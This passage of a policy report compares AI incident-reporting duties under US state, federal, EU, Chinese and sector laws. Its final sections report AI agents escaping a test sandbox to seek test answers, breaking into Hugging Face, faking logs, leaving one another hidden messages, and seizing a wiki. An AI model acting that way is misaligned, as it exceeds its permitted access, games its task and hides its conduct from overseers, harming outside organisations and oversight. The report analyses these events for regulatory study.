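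California's 24-hour rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but three of the four categories of critical safety incident require harm to have happened already. The rule can therefore speed up a warning about continuing danger after a first injury, or about a deceptive model. It does not cover a stolen model that looks likely to hurt someone soon but has not yet done so. The developer must notify whichever authority is appropriate to the danger. The law does not make clear whether this notice replaces the 15-day report, so filing both would be safer.

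The reports can be very short. None of the three laws requires a final report, an analysis of the cause or a list of victims, whereas the EU's Code of Practice calls for all three from its signatories in some form. A developer that learns more may amend its report, but does not have to. New York's new office may impose additional reporting requirements by regulation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers will pay for that office through fees.

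Members of the public can also report incidents. California already accepts their reports through the same portal that developers use, which is described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The state must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

Reports are protected from public requests, but officials can still share them within government. California officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Each state must also produce an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

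In California and Illinois, only large frontier developers face the civil penalty for failing to report. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million has the same duty, but these provisions set no fine if it fails to report. The penalties are modest even for the largest companies. New York originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendment cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million. A model provider with annual turnover of $10 billion could face an EU fine of up to $300 million.

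In Illinois, the duty to report incidents probably begins in 2027, with the rest of the law. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed act, applies the date 1 January 2028 only to the safety framework and the audits. Its section on incident reports has no separate start date. Davis Wright Tremaine, however, lists incident reports in a sentence that opens with the 2028 date.

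### Internal use, federal equivalents and audits

Frontier developers use their own models before releasing them, often as agents with access to company systems. California therefore requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. A developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. New York and Illinois have similar requirements.

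The quarterly summaries cover the company's assessments, not incidents, so an official may learn from them that a model has become better at evading oversight without learning of any case in which it did. When an incident report arrives, the summaries may help the office compare the event with what the developer had considered likely. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

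All three states allow a developer to meet the reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. In New York, the office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that wants to use the federal standard must declare this to the office. Following that standard then counts as complying with New York's reporting rules, and failing to follow it counts as a violation.

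This arrangement could give voluntary federal guidance legal force. Once a state had designated a guidance document and a developer had opted in, the developer would break state law by departing from the guidance. But to be designated, the guidance would have to set reporting requirements at least as demanding as the state's. A recommendation to notify the government, without setting a deadline, would probably not qualify in a state with a 72-hour deadline.

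Illinois adds the condition that the federal standard must require independent audits as rigorous as its own. Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

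It is less clear whether the auditor must check incident reports. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the act's obligations generally. The engrossed bill limits the audit to "this Section", which covers the safety framework, while the duty to report incidents is in the next section. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor should at least examine that process. An auditor who follows the narrower reading might not check whether the developer should have reported a particular event to the state.

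Employees are another possible source of information about unreported incidents. California and Illinois prohibit retaliation against staff responsible for handling critical safety risks who report a violation of the law to the authorities, but New York's act has no such protection.

### What the federal government has asked for

In September 2026, President Trump signed an AI safety accord with the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Trump called it "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it is not legally binding.

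In October, after Anthropic disclosed visa applications that its model had filed, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report and immediately remedy rogue behaviour by their products. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the task force called compliance a national security obligation and not a voluntary step. Its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement.

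The White House task force called its reporting demand mandatory, but it cannot create a general reporting duty for private companies by issuing a statement. That would take a statute or a regulation made under one. Companies may still comply because the federal government is an important customer and can put pressure on them in other ways. But the task force set no legal test for which incidents must be reported, so a company that decided an incident was too minor to report would have no test to check that decision against.

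At its first formal meeting on 15 October, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The participants discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan.

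The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. Three of the practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer notes that the guidance also creates channels for reporting near misses to the three agencies.

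The federal guidance covers many events that the state laws leave out. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or contacts an outsider without instructions may have caused what the agencies call a control incident, even if nobody is hurt and the agent did not deceive anyone. The guidance excludes events whose primary cause was an attacker directing the agent, for example through malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Michael's proposed system would include hacks and jailbreaks, so the two federal efforts overlap only partly.

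By mid-November, the administration appears to have moved from warnings to incentives. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent, describes a task force recommendation that federal agencies limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The post is weak evidence on its own, but the approach would fit the long-standing concern that fear of punishment discourages reporting. Federal agencies could not waive penalties that a state attorney general may seek.

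On 3 December, the task force and the companies set deadlines for four goals of the September accord. One goal was to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). These deadlines are also nonbinding.

| Measure | Legally binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| September accord and its December deadlines | No |
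| Task force's demand for immediate disclosure | No legal basis or penalty stated |
| Reporting system assigned to Emil Michael | No, still in development |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No, expressly voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Not until January 2027 |

Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI systems break out of their limits. This is accurate for federal reporting and nearly accurate for California, where the high threshold lets companies decide whether to report most such events.

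Bills before Congress would put frontier developers under a federal regulator, but none had become law by early December 2026. A future federal law could override the state duties. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

### China, South Korea and other countries

Article 14 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, requires providers to report illegal content and illegal use to the competent authorities. A provider that discovers illegal content must also promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the model. If a user is breaking the law through the service, the provider must also keep records and take action such as restricting or suspending the account.

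The measures set no deadline for these reports. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a company is only testing internally. Illegal content includes material that the state considers politically subversive, so a Chinese provider may have to report a chatbot's political answer, which no US or EU incident rule would cover. The provider may have no duty under Article 14, however, to report an agent that escapes its test environment without producing illegal content.

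China sets much shorter deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents. The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since 1 November 2025, give operators of critical information infrastructure one hour to report an incident graded "relatively major" or worse. Most other network operators have four hours. Relatively major incidents include a leak of more than one million people's personal information and direct economic losses above 5 million yuan. After dealing with the incident, the operator has 30 days to submit a full analysis.

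These measures cover software defects and failures as well as attacks, though they are not specific to AI. If an AI agent wiped a company's customer database, the operator could have to report it within hours, even if nobody had hacked the agent. That deadline is far shorter than any in the state laws or the EU AI Act, and a company can meet it only if the staff who first notice a failure know whom to call.

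South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, a threshold set by decree. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a risk management system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. An operator may need to describe its handling of an incident in that submission, but the act as passed does not require a separate notice when the incident happens.

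The Korean minister can investigate suspected violations and order an operator to correct them. An operator that ignores such an order can be fined up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

Japan's 2025 law promoting AI research and use asks businesses to cooperate with government policy but creates no duty to report incidents. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have required those responsible for high-impact systems to notify a minister of actual or likely material harm, but the bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. India's 2022 cybersecurity directions require organisations to report attacks or suspicious activity affecting AI systems within six hours. An Indian company whose model caused harm without any sign of such activity would probably not have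 to report it under these directions.

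## Reporting duties for cars, medical devices, banks and data breaches

Many AI failures are reportable under laws that regulate a sector or a type of harm, whether or not those laws mention AI. If a driverless taxi hits a cyclist in the United States, its operator must notify the road-safety agency. If a diagnostic program may have contributed to a patient's death, its manufacturer must notify the medical device regulator. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* says the vast majority of AI deployments fall outside any incident reporting framework, but it considers only laws written for AI. Older laws fill part of the gap, which is especially important in the EU while Article 73 has no practical effect.

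Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend extending existing reporting systems to AI where possible, instead of building parallel ones. For example, failures of AI medical devices would go to the device regulator, and AI failures in aviation to the aviation reporting system. Each sector's regulator already has investigators and legal powers, but its definitions and forms reflect failures common before AI, and some AI errors do not resemble those.

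### Crashes involving automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has required reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The current version of the requirement, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), was issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts for three years from the date of issue. It applies only to the car makers, technology developers and fleet operators that NHTSA names in it. NHTSA named 106 companies as of May 2026, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). In the same notice, the agency decided to keep the order in its current form and said it planned to turn it into a regulation.

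The order distinguishes automated driving systems (ADS), which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions, from Level 2 driver assistance systems, which control steering and speed but require a human driver to pay attention throughout. For both, the company has to report a crash only if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The 30 seconds allow for the time it takes to hand control back to a person, and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on.

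| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital for treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Other crash with property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the following month | No report |
| Other crash with less property damage | 15th of the following month, if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something | No report |

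A crash can count even if the injured person was outside the automated vehicle or the airbag deployed in another vehicle. The company has five calendar days to report from when it has "notice" of the crash, which NHTSA defines very broadly. A news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit is enough, even if the company has not verified the facts. The state AI laws give frontier developers more leeway because they require discovery or reasonable belief.

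Before June 2025, companies had one day to report a death, a hospital-treated injury or a crash involving a vulnerable road user, and ten days to send an update. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains why the agency changed the one-day deadline: it forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, the agency's own follow-up often began several days later, and most companies contacted the agency directly about especially noteworthy crashes. A very short deadline for reporting AI incidents would likewise be of little use if the regulator could not act on the reports at once. However, NHTSA now relies on companies to volunteer news of crashes in the first few days, and those with something to hide are the least likely to do so.

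The amendment also ended the requirement to report Level 2 crashes in which a tow-away was the only trigger, and minor collisions in which another vehicle hit the automated one. NHTSA argues that "fender benders" are less likely to reveal a defect. It declined to add near misses, or cases in which the automation avoided a collision, because they would increase the reporting burden. A company may therefore have hundreds of records of hard braking near pedestrians that the order doesn't require it to send to NHTSA, although it must still report any safety defect it finds.

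A company that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What NHTSA publishes and how many reports it has received

NHTSA publishes the crash reports as downloadable data files and updates them monthly. Most AI incident reports under the EU and state laws will never be public in this form. The agency's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, lists three fields that a company may ask to keep confidential: the version of the automation, the narrative of the crash, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for. These are probably the fields an outsider would most need to work out why a system failed. The agency also removes personal information, including the exact date and part of the vehicle's identification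 number.

There are more reports than crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, started with 3,773 ADS filings covering incidents up to August 2026. Jang then removed superseded versions of reports, crashes without verified ADS engagement, crashes in parking lots and duplicate reports of the same event, which left 2,668 distinct incidents. The original count of filings was about 40% higher.

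Many of these crashes were minor. Jang applied a written test of whether a reasonable person would expect a crash to be reported to the police. Of the 2,450 incidents left after further exclusions, 626, or about a quarter, met or might have met this test. The low reporting threshold gives NHTSA information about events that police statistics would miss, but it also brings in many reports that lead to no action.

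A crash report also does not establish that the automation was at fault. NHTSA's Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, examined 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of the crashes that occurred with the system engaged. In rear-end collisions, it was the vehicle struck 97% of the time. But stopping abruptly can provoke a rear-end collision, so being struck does not by itself show that the system was not at fault.

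NHTSA expects 3,704 initial reports a year on Level 2 systems and 5,425 on automated driving systems (ADS). It says the Level 2 estimate matches what it has received under the revised rules. The ADS estimate is higher than the total number of filings Jang counted over about five years, so NHTSA appears to assume rapid growth in driverless fleets.

Level 2 reports are less complete because most of these cars belong to private owners. If a car does not transmit crash data, its manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. Companies also do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so the reports alone are not enough to determine which system is safer.

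### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same reporting rules to AI devices as to pacemakers and infusion pumps. Under Part 803 of its regulations, a manufacturer must report when it receives information that reasonably suggests its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. Even if no one was harmed, it must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again.

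"May have caused or contributed to" is a deliberately low threshold. It includes harm from poor design, inadequate labelling and user error, and reporting does not require the manufacturer to accept that its product was to blame. For example, an AI program might mark a chest scan as normal, a radiologist might agree, and the patient might later die of a tumour visible on the scan. The program may have contributed to the missed diagnosis, and so to the death, even though the radiologist made the final decision.

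The manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days to report an event after becoming aware of it. The limit falls to five working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports. Hospitals and similar facilities have ten working days. They report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but serious injuries only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they do not know who made the device. They may report malfunctions that hurt nobody, but they do not have to. Gailmard and colleagues regard this combination of mandatory reports from companies and voluntary reports from clinicians and patients as a model for AI more generally.

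The reporting duty applies only to products that are legally medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot that a doctor asks for advice is probably not one. US law also excludes software that supports clinical decisions if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exclusion.

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in a person's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the general limit to 30 days while keeping shorter limits for the most serious cases.

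The regulation defines a serious incident to include events that "might have led" to death or serious deterioration, so device law covers near misses that the AI Act leaves out. Device law will also remain the main channel for reporting physical harm from AI medical devices, because Article 73 of the AI Act sets a narrower reporting duty for them.

EU manufacturers must also report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the device's balance of benefits and risks. This duty suits AI well because a model may get gradually worse as patients or scanners change. To detect such an increase, the manufacturer needs a baseline and a count of how often the device is used.

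### Why a wrong diagnosis is hard to report

The FDA's reporting form was developed around physical products. It has fields for the lot and serial number, the date of implantation, and whether the device is available for examination. For diagnostic software, an investigator would need to know the model version, the input image, the output and its confidence score, the threshold in use, and what the clinician did next. Reporters can put these details in the free-text description, but nothing ensures that they include them all, and free text is hard to search and count.

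It is also unclear when a wrong output is a malfunction. The FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Suppose a program is specified to detect 95% of tumours. In 1,000 scans that contain a tumour, it would miss about 50 when working as specified. If it misses 80, its performance has fallen, but each miss looks much like the expected ones, so a hospital that sees only a handful cannot tell that the program is missing more than it should. If a missed tumour contributes to a death, the event is reportable whether or not the program malfunctioned, but the connection may emerge only when another doctor looks at the old scan months later.

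Reports to the FDA about AI devices are consistent with this problem. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 safety events, reported between 2015 and October 2021, involving devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% involved actual harm and 66% involved hazards that could have led to harm. Only 4% were near misses in which somebody intervened in time.

Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. This figure does not establish that algorithms seldom fail, because hospital staff can easily see poor or missing images but may not notice a plausible but wrong classification. Lyell and colleagues classified 93% of the events as problems with the device and 7% as problems with its use. Problems with use were about four times as likely to involve harm. A manufacturer that investigates only whether its software ran correctly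 would miss cases in which a clinician misunderstood a correct output or relied on the device for a purpose it was not designed for.

The EU's separate regulation on laboratory and other diagnostic tests covers wrong information more directly. Its definition of an incident expressly includes harm from a medical decision taken, or not taken, based on the device's result. The FDA's wording is broad enough to cover the same cases, but a hospital employee deciding whether to file a report would find the EU definition easier to apply.

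### Banks and other financial companies

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies. It requires them to report major incidents involving information and communication technology, which includes AI. The financial company must report the incident even if an outside provider's system caused it.

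A company decides whether an incident is major in two steps. It first checks whether the incident affected critical services, such as systems that support an important business function. If so, the incident is major if an attacker gained malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data losses, or if the incident meets at least two of the following thresholds:

- it affects more than 10% of the clients using the service, more than 100,000 clients, or comparable shares of transactions or financial counterparties;
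- it lasts more than 24 hours, or a service supporting a critical or important function is down for more than two hours;
- it has an impact in at least two EU member states;
- it causes losses of data availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality that harm the business or its ability to meet regulatory requirements;
- it damages the company's reputation, for example through media coverage or repeated complaints;
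- its costs and losses exceed, or are likely to exceed, €100,000.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues consider such thresholds a useful middle ground between the EU AI Act's vague terms and California's very high numbers. A bank can measure most of them within hours, but would find it much harder to decide that quickly whether an incident had infringed fundamental rights.

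DORA also treats smaller incidents as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, occur at least twice in six months and together meet the criteria. Suppose the same fault crashes a bank's AI fraud filter three times within six months, each time blocking card payments for 50 minutes and costing the bank €40,000. No single crash reaches the thresholds for downtime or cost, but together they amount to two and a half hours and €120,000, so the bank must report them as a major incident. Companies must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest firms are exempt.

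AI laws have no equivalent of DORA's rule that several minor incidents can together count as a serious one. The EU's Code of Practice allows companies to report incidents as a group, but grouping minor incidents does not make them a serious one. Gomez and colleagues cite the use of xAI's Grok to create sexual deepfakes, which peaked at about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. They argue that an assessor looking at each image separately would rate its severity as moderate and overlook how serious the pattern was. DORA's rule would need some adaptation for such cases, because it relies on a shared root cause and on losses that a company can add up.

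A company must send the first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If it classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it still has four hours from classification. It must send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report with the root cause within one month of the latest intermediate report. The reports go to the company's national financial supervisor.

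Since May 2022, US banks have had to notify their federal regulator of computer-security incidents that have materially disrupted or degraded their operations or services, or are reasonably likely to do so. They must give notice as soon as possible, and within 36 hours of determining that such an incident has occurred. An email or telephone call is enough, and the rule requires no follow-up report. Companies that provide services to banks must alert the affected banks as soon as possible if an incident is likely to disrupt those services materially for four hours or more.

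Both sets of rules cover disrupted or insecure systems. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of network and information systems and harms data or services. Under its criteria, data loses integrity when an unauthorised change makes it inaccurate or incomplete. A scoring model that produces wrong results after an authorised update does not fit this well. The US rule likewise requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A bank probably has to report a failed update that leaves customers unable to use their accounts, but it may have nothing to report under either rule if everything keeps running and the model starts refusing good applicants.

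A bank that wants to avoid reporting unreliable scores could reasonably decide not to report them, because the argument that they are a kind of degraded service is weak. Banking guidance on model risk calls for internal controls over such errors but sets no deadline for telling a supervisor about them.

### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies across sectors. The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, known as the controller, must notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It need not do so if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must generally tell the affected people as well. A controller that does not have all the facts can supply them in stages, and one that misses the deadline must explain why.

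A data breach can happen without an attacker. The GDPR covers any breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access. An AI agent may therefore cause a reportable breach by emailing a customer list to the wrong person or deleting patient records by mistake. A chatbot that invents a criminal conviction for a real person probably does not, since the false statement does not result from a breach of security. It may still violate the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, but such a violation does not trigger the 72-hour duty to report.

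If an AI provider processes the data for a customer, it must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay, and the customer then notifies the authority. A controller must also document every breach, including those it does not report, so that the authority can check its decisions. The law therefore requires the part of an incident log that covers personal data breaches. An organisation that fails to notify can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

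Breach notification in the United States falls largely under state law. Gailmard and colleagues note that by 2022 all 50 states required private businesses to notify people whose personally identifiable information was involved in a security breach.

### Several reports for one failure

The hypothetical bank's faulty update could trigger three of these duties. Suppose the bank discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday, 10 January 2028, that applicants can see each other's files, and classifies this as a major incident under DORA at 3 p.m. Its first notification to the financial supervisor is due by 7 p.m. that day, and its GDPR notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Rejecting applicants of one nationality probably falls outside both laws, but the provider may have to report it under Article 73 within 15 days.

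| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Standing General Order | Specified crash with ADS or Level 2 engaged within the previous 30 seconds | NHTSA | 5 days, or the 15th of the following month for less severe ADS crashes |
| US device rules, manufacturers | Device may have caused or contributed to death or serious injury, or a malfunction could do so if repeated | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days for urgent cases |
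| US device rules, hospitals | Device may have caused or contributed to death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer for deaths, usually only the manufacturer for injuries | 10 working days |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Incident that led, or might have led, to death, serious deterioration in health or a serious public health threat | National device authority | 15 days, 10 days or 2 days, depending on severity |
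| EU DORA | Major technology incident at a financial company | National financial supervisor | 4 hours from classification and at most 24 hours from awareness, then 72 hours and one month for later reports |
| US bank notification rule | Computer-security incident that materially disrupts or degrades a bank, or is reasonably likely to | Bank's federal regulator | 36 hours from determination |
| EU GDPR | Personal data breach, unless unlikely to create a risk to people | Data protection authority | 72 hours from awareness |

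The European Commission proposed a single entry point for such reports in November 2025. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run a portal where an organisation could submit information once and have it forwarded to the right authorities. The portal would cover notifications under the GDPR, DORA, the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, and the EU's rules on electronic identity and critical entities. The same package would extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require notification only for breaches likely to create a high risk.

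This proposal is separate from the amendment to the AI Act that became law in July 2026, and the portal is not yet available. Under the Commission's text, organisations would not have to use it until about 18 months after the proposed law enters into force, so the bank would probably still be filing separate reports in January 2028. Even with the portal, the bank would have to check each law's threshold and deadline. The Commission's proposal does not cover serious incidents under the AI Act, so the provider would still have to send its report on the rejected applicants by a different route.

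## Which events cross the reporting threshold

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The OpenAI models were looking for the test answers, and nobody had told them to attack an outside company.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* calls it the most consequential AI security incident to date, but lawyers and officials disagree about whether any AI law required OpenAI to report it.

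### The US state definition

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply the definition of a critical safety incident shared by California, New York and Illinois to a break-in. Only California's law was in force at the time. Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The break-in injured nobody and caused limited financial losses, so only the fourth category, deception, could apply. An event must meet all three elements of that category.

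The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to hide their actions or had just used every available means to solve the task. Later evidence makes deception more likely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September. However, Küsters concludes from a talk by OpenAI staff that concealment was not the main problem, and that some of the models' written reasoning seemed to acknowledge that their actions were illegitimate. A model that writes down what it is doing is harder to call deceptive, even if nobody reads that reasoning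 in time.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met, because OpenAI's evaluation measured how well the models could hack and they know of no sign that OpenAI designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, however, reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's wording favours Arnold and Llerena's reading, because it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. If the exclusion covered every safety test, developers would never have to report deception during testing, when their models often have the fewest safeguards.

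Finally, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest element to meet. Almost any gain in capability increases the possible consequences of an agent's actions, and this break-in fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and the models arguably did both. The incident lacked only the scale, and a developer can do little more than guess whether a similar agent would cause far more damage in, say, a hospital network.

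At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, said that the event did not meet the SB 53 threshold, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. He did not say in his answer which element was missing, and he spoke before METR published its findings in late August. Cal OES does not appear to have changed its position since. In September, it told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company.

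The legislators' background paper for the hearing, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes reportable incidents as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits the deception category, the only one that could have applied, so the legislators may not have had it in mind.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company must already know a great deal about an event to decide whether it is reportable, even though reports are meant to produce that knowledge. OpenAI's position supports their objection. At the hearing, 20 days after the company publicly acknowledged the incident, its representative John Lindsay said he could not yet give a categorical legal classification because the investigation was still under way. If the event had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would already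 have passed.

SB 53's computing threshold also excludes some events. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 140,000 logs from its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, according to CalMatters. An incident involving only that model would fall outside SB 53, however much harm or deception it involved. Guru asked whether the state should lower the threshold.

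The law's narrow scope is partly the result of compromise. In September 2025, a California Assembly committee listed changes that legislators had made to SB 53 to address opposition, including raising the revenue threshold for large developers and excluding models below the computing threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier and stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right. But OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, also asked California to strengthen it in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

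### The same event under the EU AI Act

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face incident, but whether it had to is less clear. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that the incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

Küsters, of the think tank CEP, believes the event probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market, and OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. He adds that the reporting duty in Article 55 applies only to providers of models already on the market.

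This argument does not fit all the facts, because more than one model took part. One of them was already public, according to a Politico article quoted by the California Assembly, and testing a public model is hard to describe as testing before release. The exemption applies more convincingly to the unreleased model, and it could fully cover a future incident involving only unreleased models.

Even if the exemption did not apply, the break-in would have to qualify as a serious incident, and it is not obvious which of the Act's four harms it caused. The damage to Hugging Face's systems might be serious harm to property. A leak of personal data might infringe EU rules that protect fundamental rights, but OpenAI told the California hearing that it had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, seems a better fit because it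 sets a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI therefore had good reason to notify the AI Office in any case, so its notification does not settle whether the Act required one.

Küsters considers the exemption a structural problem because developers carry out their most demanding capability tests before release. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents involving test flights as well as certified aircraft. He wants the European Commission to explain, in the Code of Practice or in guidance, how companies should report serious incidents that happen during these tests.

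### The wiki, RubyGems and visa-form incidents

Three less harmful incidents came to light in September and October 2026. In the first, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in May and used it as a message board. Reuters made this public in September. SB 53 did not cover the takeover, according to Mission Local, and OpenAI did not report it to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

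An abandoned website is worth little, so taking one over would hardly count as serious harm to property. But agents seized an outsider's website to communicate with one another two months before agents from the same company broke into Hugging Face. Such important warnings don't count under a legal test based on damage.

Independent security researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, including by trying to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

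Failing to report the event broke the law only if it was a serious incident. A failed attempt to exploit a vulnerability would cause none of the four harms, so OpenAI may have had nothing to report even if the researchers are right. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be, and suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly. Outsiders cannot easily check that interpretation, since OpenAI decides whether an event is reportable and holds most of the evidence.

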